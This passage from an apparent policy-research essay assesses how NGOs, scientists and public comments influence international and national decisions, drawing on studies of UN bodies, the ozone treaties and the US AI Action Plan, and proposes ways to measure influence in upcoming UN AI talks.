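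The quickest method is to measure preference attainment. A researcher lists what each participant wanted before the talks and counts how much of it appears in the final text. This works for hundreds of participants at once, but it measures success, which may be due to luck.

The share of a group's demands that states adopt can overstate the group's influence. For example, a coalition of AI safety groups could send the UN 20 demands, see states adopt 12, and report a success rate of 60%, even though a major bloc of governments had called for ten of those 12 before the coalition wrote its list.

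| The coalition's demands | Adopted | Rejected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already backed by the bloc | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Not backed by the bloc | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Even the two remaining successes may overstate the coalition's influence. Suppose states also adopted three of 20 similar proposals that came from individual diplomats and had no support from the bloc or any outside group. At that 15% rate, states would have adopted one or two of the coalition's ten unbacked demands without it.

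The count can also understate the coalition's influence. If its members had spent the previous year persuading the bloc's negotiators, the ten "easy" demands were their greatest achievement. The number of demands met because of the coalition could be anything from 0 to 12, and more counting will not narrow that range.

Process tracing can show whether a group influenced a decision. The researcher uses drafts, letters and interviews to reconstruct how a single decision came about, testing rival explanations at each step. For one of the two unbacked demands, evidence of influence would be that the first draft lacked the clause, the coalition then sent its wording to a delegation, and the delegation proposed the same wording before it appeared in the next draft. If the delegation had proposed it before hearing from the coalition, the claim of influence fails. Unusual wording such as "meaningful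 human control" is easier to trace through the weapons talks than a general demand for safety.

Tracing one clause to its source can take months, and private talks leave few records. People also tend to overstate their own part in a success. Researchers prefer to study famous campaigns, such as the one against landmines, so case studies taken together can make NGOs look more influential than they usually are.

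A survey experiment avoids the selection problem by assigning respondents to groups at random. The researcher might tell half of them that NGOs helped prepare a climate agreement and the other half that only governments did, then ask everyone how acceptable the agreement is. The two halves are alike on average, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the description. However, the method only measures what the public thinks of a process and can't identify who influenced it.

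### Studies of many organisations

In *The Opening Up of International Organizations*, a 2013 book, Tallberg, Sommerer, Squatrito and Jönsson examined the rules of almost 300 international bodies from 1950 to 2010. Outside groups' access grew considerably but varied a lot, even between bodies of the same organisation. Organisations opened up partly because they needed expertise, local knowledge or information on whether states were keeping their promises. The book's data are about access, so they can't be used to estimate how much access changes decisions.

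Two years later, Tallberg, Dellmuth, Agné and Duit studied NGOs' influence. They surveyed NGOs involved in the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and three regional organisations: the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. Of the 900 NGOs they contacted in 2011 and 2012, 423 completed the questionnaire. Each NGO rated its own influence from 1 to 10 and reported how often it supplied information and how many opportunities it had to take part.

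| | UN | UNEP | Regional organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGOs in the main analysis | 173 | 55 | 57 |
| Share rating their influence 6 or higher | 45% | 25% | 53% |
| Difference between no access and many opportunities | 1.6 points | 3.3 points | 3.6 points |
| Difference between never supplying information and doing so very often | 2.3 points | No robust direct effect | No clear effect |

The study is based on the theory that officials give NGOs access in exchange for expertise and news of what affected people think. The UN results fit this well, because NGOs that supplied more information also had more access, and both were associated with higher influence. Neither having more staff nor campaigning in the media made a clear difference. Of the 19 diplomats and UN officials the researchers also interviewed, 87% stressed information or informal contacts as the way to have an impact. A French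 diplomat called a loud message "useless" if it cannot fit into the diplomatic process.

This is encouraging for a small group of AI researchers with something to teach diplomats, but the numbers call for caution. The same person rated an NGO's access and its influence, so an optimistic respondent would rate both highly, and this alone could produce a link between them. Influence may also lead to access, because officials invite back people they found useful. Tallberg and colleagues checked for deliberate exaggeration. For example, NGOs that depend on membership fees have a reason to exaggerate, but they rated themselves no higher than other NGOs did. This rules out one motive for inflated answers, but ordinary optimism could still have inflated them.

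The survey suggests that a larger staff adds little once an NGO has access. It can't rule out that money matters for gaining access, because 195 of the 223 UN respondents already had accreditation, and about half of the NGOs that declined the telephone survey said they lacked the resources to take part. The price of two trips from Nairobi suggests that money does matter at that stage.

In their 2022 book *Rethinking Participation in Global Governance*, Pauwelyn, Maggetti, Büthe and Berman used case studies to examine reforms that gave previously marginalised participants new seats, votes, consultations or funding in global finance and health bodies, such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization. To avoid relying on the biggest developing countries, they paired each with another country, for example Brazil with Argentina and China with Vietnam. Durkee (2024) reviews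 the book under the same title.

The editors found that participation by those previously excluded had risen, in many cases clearly because of the reforms. Larger developing countries gained more than smaller ones. In health, many participants lacked the resources to use their new rights. The editors described their evidence on influence as plentiful but only "circumstantial". They also found some evidence that newcomers had more influence when they brought technical or political expertise.

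The book is weaker evidence about NGOs than its subject suggests, because most of its case studies cover governments. Its results may also depend on timing. The financial crisis of 2007–08 made rich countries need the cooperation of poorer ones, and the finance reforms might have been much smaller without the crisis.

The survey and the case studies have different weaknesses, but both suggest that expertise helps outsiders gain access. Durkee concludes that outsiders should tell organisations what they know instead of appealing to inclusiveness. That is good advice for any single group, but if every international body granted access on the basis of expertise, it would mostly hear from people who already have laboratories, data and research staff.

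### Does the public care who takes part?

In 2013 Bernauer and Gampfer used survey experiments to study whether ordinary people accept UN climate talks as a proper way to make decisions. They found that involving civil society could increase public support, particularly when people knew about it.

A government can therefore gain from admitting NGOs even if it ignores them, so it has a motive to offer them access without influence. The gain is probably smaller outside an experiment, because survey respondents read about the participants just before giving their opinion, while hardly anyone watching the news learns who attended a UN meeting.

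People may also doubt that consultation changes anything. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites an OECD finding that only 32% of people in OECD countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. An experiment on AI could test this by telling some respondents that experts attended the talks, and others that governments changed a text because of what the experts said. If only the second description raised support, governments would gain little from inviting experts just for show.

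### Scientists and the ozone treaties

Scientists may influence states differently from NGOs that trade information for access. In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. In his account, governments that face an unfamiliar problem turn to these experts, who define the problem and tell governments what is at stake for them. This changes what states want as well as how they pursue it. Some of the experts become officials or advisers, and if members of the same network advise several governments, those governments' positions move closer together.

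Haas's best-known example was the protection of the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 states signed a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, states agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out.

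Haas argued that atmospheric scientists and their allies in government agencies, especially in the United States, had made this possible. States had no other obvious reason to restrict a cheap, useful product over damage most people could not see.

Karen Litfin, another political scientist, disputed how directly the science had influenced the agreement. When states negotiated in Montreal, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone loss over Antarctica, and the negotiators officially left it out of their calculations. Litfin gave more credit to officials who selected and presented the science so that it supported early action. In her account, the knowledge mattered, but scientists did not control how governments used it.

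Other critics pointed to states' interests. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued in 1994 that a state's position depends on how badly the problem would hurt it and how much a solution would cost. The American estimates fit their argument. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth trillions, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, so a government acting only in its own interest would sign. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had supported international limits since 1986, when it faced possible American rules that might not bind its foreign competitors.

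But the estimate of benefits itself came from science. Without Molina and Rowland, no official would have known there were cancers to prevent. The interest-based explanation works well for differences between countries and for the years after scientists had established the danger, but it doesn't explain how the subject got onto the agenda.

In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify ending CFC production. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within about ten days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The cost of substitutes can hardly have changed in that time, so the new evidence was probably decisive. DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes, which made the evidence easier to accept.

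Climate change is the harder case. Scientists have agreed on its main cause for decades and have a permanent UN panel, but fossil fuels are far more important to most economies than CFCs were. The science put the subject on the agenda and keeps it there, but economic interests have slowed emissions cuts. Scientists seem to influence states most when a problem is new, they agree on it, and acting on their advice is affordable.

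AI meets the first of these conditions better than the others. Researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is, and instruments cannot measure it the way they measure ozone. Restricting the most advanced models would also be expensive for the countries that hope to lead in AI. Testing models and reporting incidents cost much less than stopping development, so scientists have a better chance of persuading governments to agree to them.

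### What governments did with comments on AI

National consultations are the nearest thing to evidence on AI itself. In the largest documented case, the White House asked in early 2025 for ideas for an AI Action Plan and published 10,068 responses. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort them. They counted 16 from large technology companies and 249 from smaller ones and their investors. They discarded 485 as too vague or off-topic and put the remaining 9,318 under civil society, a broad category that included individuals, trade groups and PepsiCo.

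*AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compared the July 2025 Plan with 755 comments from organisations.

| Frequent request | In the Plan? |
|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Yes |
| Data centres and energy supply | Yes, going further than commenters had suggested |
| Cooperation between government and the private sector | Yes |
| Guidance on copyright | No |
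| A federal privacy law | No |
| Limits on high-risk uses | No clear ones |

The three matches are like the ten demands that the bloc already supported, because a government seeking AI dominance would have wanted data centres anyway. The president had set that goal in an order in January, before anyone could comment. According to NITRD, the federal office that published the responses, the Plan's purpose was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies unnecessary burdens.

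The number of respondents who raised an issue clearly did not decide whether it went into the Plan. IAPP reports that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded were worried about copyright, but the Plan doesn't mention it. The Plan did prioritise fighting "woke AI", which few organisations had asked for.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the Plan with the comments using topic modelling, in which software groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. It found that the Plan mostly reflects private-sector concerns and gives less space to those of individuals. This is a rough measure of preference attainment. Companies may have persuaded the White House, or the two may have agreed from the start. Shared topics do not prove agreement either, since a comment in favour of state AI laws and one against them would use many of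 the same words.

Companies within "the private sector" also wanted different things. Carvão and colleagues note that OpenAI asked for federal rules to override state laws, while Anthropic wanted strict export controls and compulsory tests of models that could threaten national security. The Plan put pressure on states' AI laws and stressed export controls, so it partly matched each company's requests. It did not include compulsory testing, the request closest to those of AI safety groups.

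Aaronson and Moreno looked for signs that three governments had listened to public comments on AI. A 2024 US consultation on openly published AI models drew 326 comments, but the resulting report did not show how the comments had affected it. Colombia gave people nine days to comment on its AI roadmap, received 73 responses, and published the final version six days later with its structure and content largely unchanged. Australia received 510 submissions in 2023, and its interim response linked public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group on AI safeguards.

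The two researchers rate none of the three governments as responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which responded to particular submissions and set up a body that people had asked for, though it lasted only until September 2024.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) went further by describing in its final version how it had used the more than 60 submissions received on a published draft. This is close to what 32 organisations asked the UN to do before the Geneva meeting. Doing this is much easier with 60 submissions than with 1,532, but the UN could group similar proposals and answer each group once.

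Even a reply to a comment does not prove that the comment influenced the decision. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Love, who examined 854 American federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, particularly those from well-resourced groups, because showing that they had considered them helps to defend a rule in court. UN co-chairs do not have to defend their texts in court, but they do have to stay on good terms with participants, which gives them a different reason to mention an idea without acting on it.

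Tran and colleagues studied the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on US AI policy. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did in comments of the same length, and civil society groups cited more than three times as many. So companies were not overwhelming officials with research, at least in public comments. They may not need to, since they have other ways to reach officials, such as lobbying and testifying to Congress. The study measures the evidence commenters supplied, not whether officials used it, and UN delegates may not read the research that commenters cite.

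Companies also have influence when governments seek outside advice. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy, finds that industry appears to have played the most central role in most state AI committees, ahead of government and academics. It also finds that many recommendations are too vague to apply, such as Alaska's call for legal protections against "misuse of AI". It is hard to tell whose views prevailed in such cases, because the text commits nobody to anything specific.

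### The AI summits

Governments have also held a series of AI summits outside the UN, from Bletchley in 2023 to New Delhi in February 2026. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers invite civil society to more and more panels but seldom let it help set the agenda or make decisions. In New Delhi, officials kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company chiefs. The writers organised an event at that summit and campaign for a larger role for civil society, so they have a stake in the matter, but their account is consistent with complaints about the UN's Geneva meeting.

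A survey after the Paris summit of February 2025 recorded what groups wanted before later decisions were made, so the two can be roughly compared. In *10 AI Governance Priorities*, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) asked 44 civil society organisations, think tanks and academic institutions to rank ten measures. A measure's score is the average of its points, with ten for each first place, nine for each second place and so on.

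| Measure | Rank and score | International result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding red lines for AI | 1st (7.25) | No global agreement |
| Compulsory independent audits | 2nd (6.52) | No global agreement |
| Regular independent scientific reports | 7th (4.21) | The Scientific Panel's preliminary report |
| Regular high-level summits | 10th (3.16) | New Delhi in 2026, Geneva planned for 2027 |

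The groups got two of these four measures, but both were near the bottom of their list, and neither was new. States had committed to a scientific panel in September 2024, five months before the survey, and the summits were already under way. States have not agreed to the measures the groups cared about most, which would have bound companies or governments. States likewise kept the UN advisory body's least demanding recommendations.

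### What carries over to UN talks on AI

The finding most likely to carry over to the AI talks is that outsiders get a hearing more easily when they offer useful information, because it comes from research on the UN itself and small delegations have said they need technical help. It should apply best to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, where participants can explain technical matters without threatening any state's military interests. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that information mattered less in the regional organisations partly because more of the NGOs there worked on security and human rights, where states guard their control closely. The talks on cyber security and weapons are more like those areas than the Panel and the Dialogue are.

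Experts who get a hearing may still change little. The security researchers in the cybercrime talks had expertise and access, but states did not give them the protection they wanted. The survey's averages are consistent with many such cases, since more than half of the UN NGOs rated their own influence at 5 or lower.

In the fields that older studies cover, such as human rights and the environment, NGOs often know things that governments don't, because they are close to the people or places concerned. In AI, the companies have most of the inside knowledge, so an independent safety group may have less to offer governments than NGOs in those fields, unless it can test models itself. This would favour organisations such as METR over those that mainly campaign, but nobody has tested whether it does at the UN.

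Another difference is that AI models can change substantially between the opening of a UN consultation and the meeting it prepares for, whereas scientists had 13 years between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. This rapid change may make experts who can bring diplomats up to date more valuable, but their advice may also be out of date by the time states agree on a text.

No one has shown that including AI experts makes the public more willing to accept UN decisions on AI, though the climate experiments make it plausible. People may see an expert from an AI company differently from an environmental campaigner, so an experiment would need to vary who the experts work for.

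The consultations before the second Dialogue in May 2027 are a chance to gather better evidence. Groups could publish their demands before governments state their positions, and researchers could record which governments already agreed. This would stop anyone from claiming credit for the ten easy demands, though it would not prove influence.

The co-chairs could also draw lots among qualified applicants for speaking slots, then compare how often proposals reached the final text for those who spoke and those who did not. One meeting would have too few speakers for this comparison. If 5% of proposals reached the final text without a speech and 10% with one, a study would need about 430 proposals in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Geneva programme had time for perhaps 80 speakers from the floor.

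The 1,532 written submissions are enough for a randomised test of whether submissions influence delegations' proposals. The UN could select half at random and send delegations a one-page summary of each. Many submissions repeat one another, so the effective sample would be smaller. The organisations left out could fairly complain, but the UN could address this by circulating the other half a few weeks later, once delegations had sent in their first proposals for the text.
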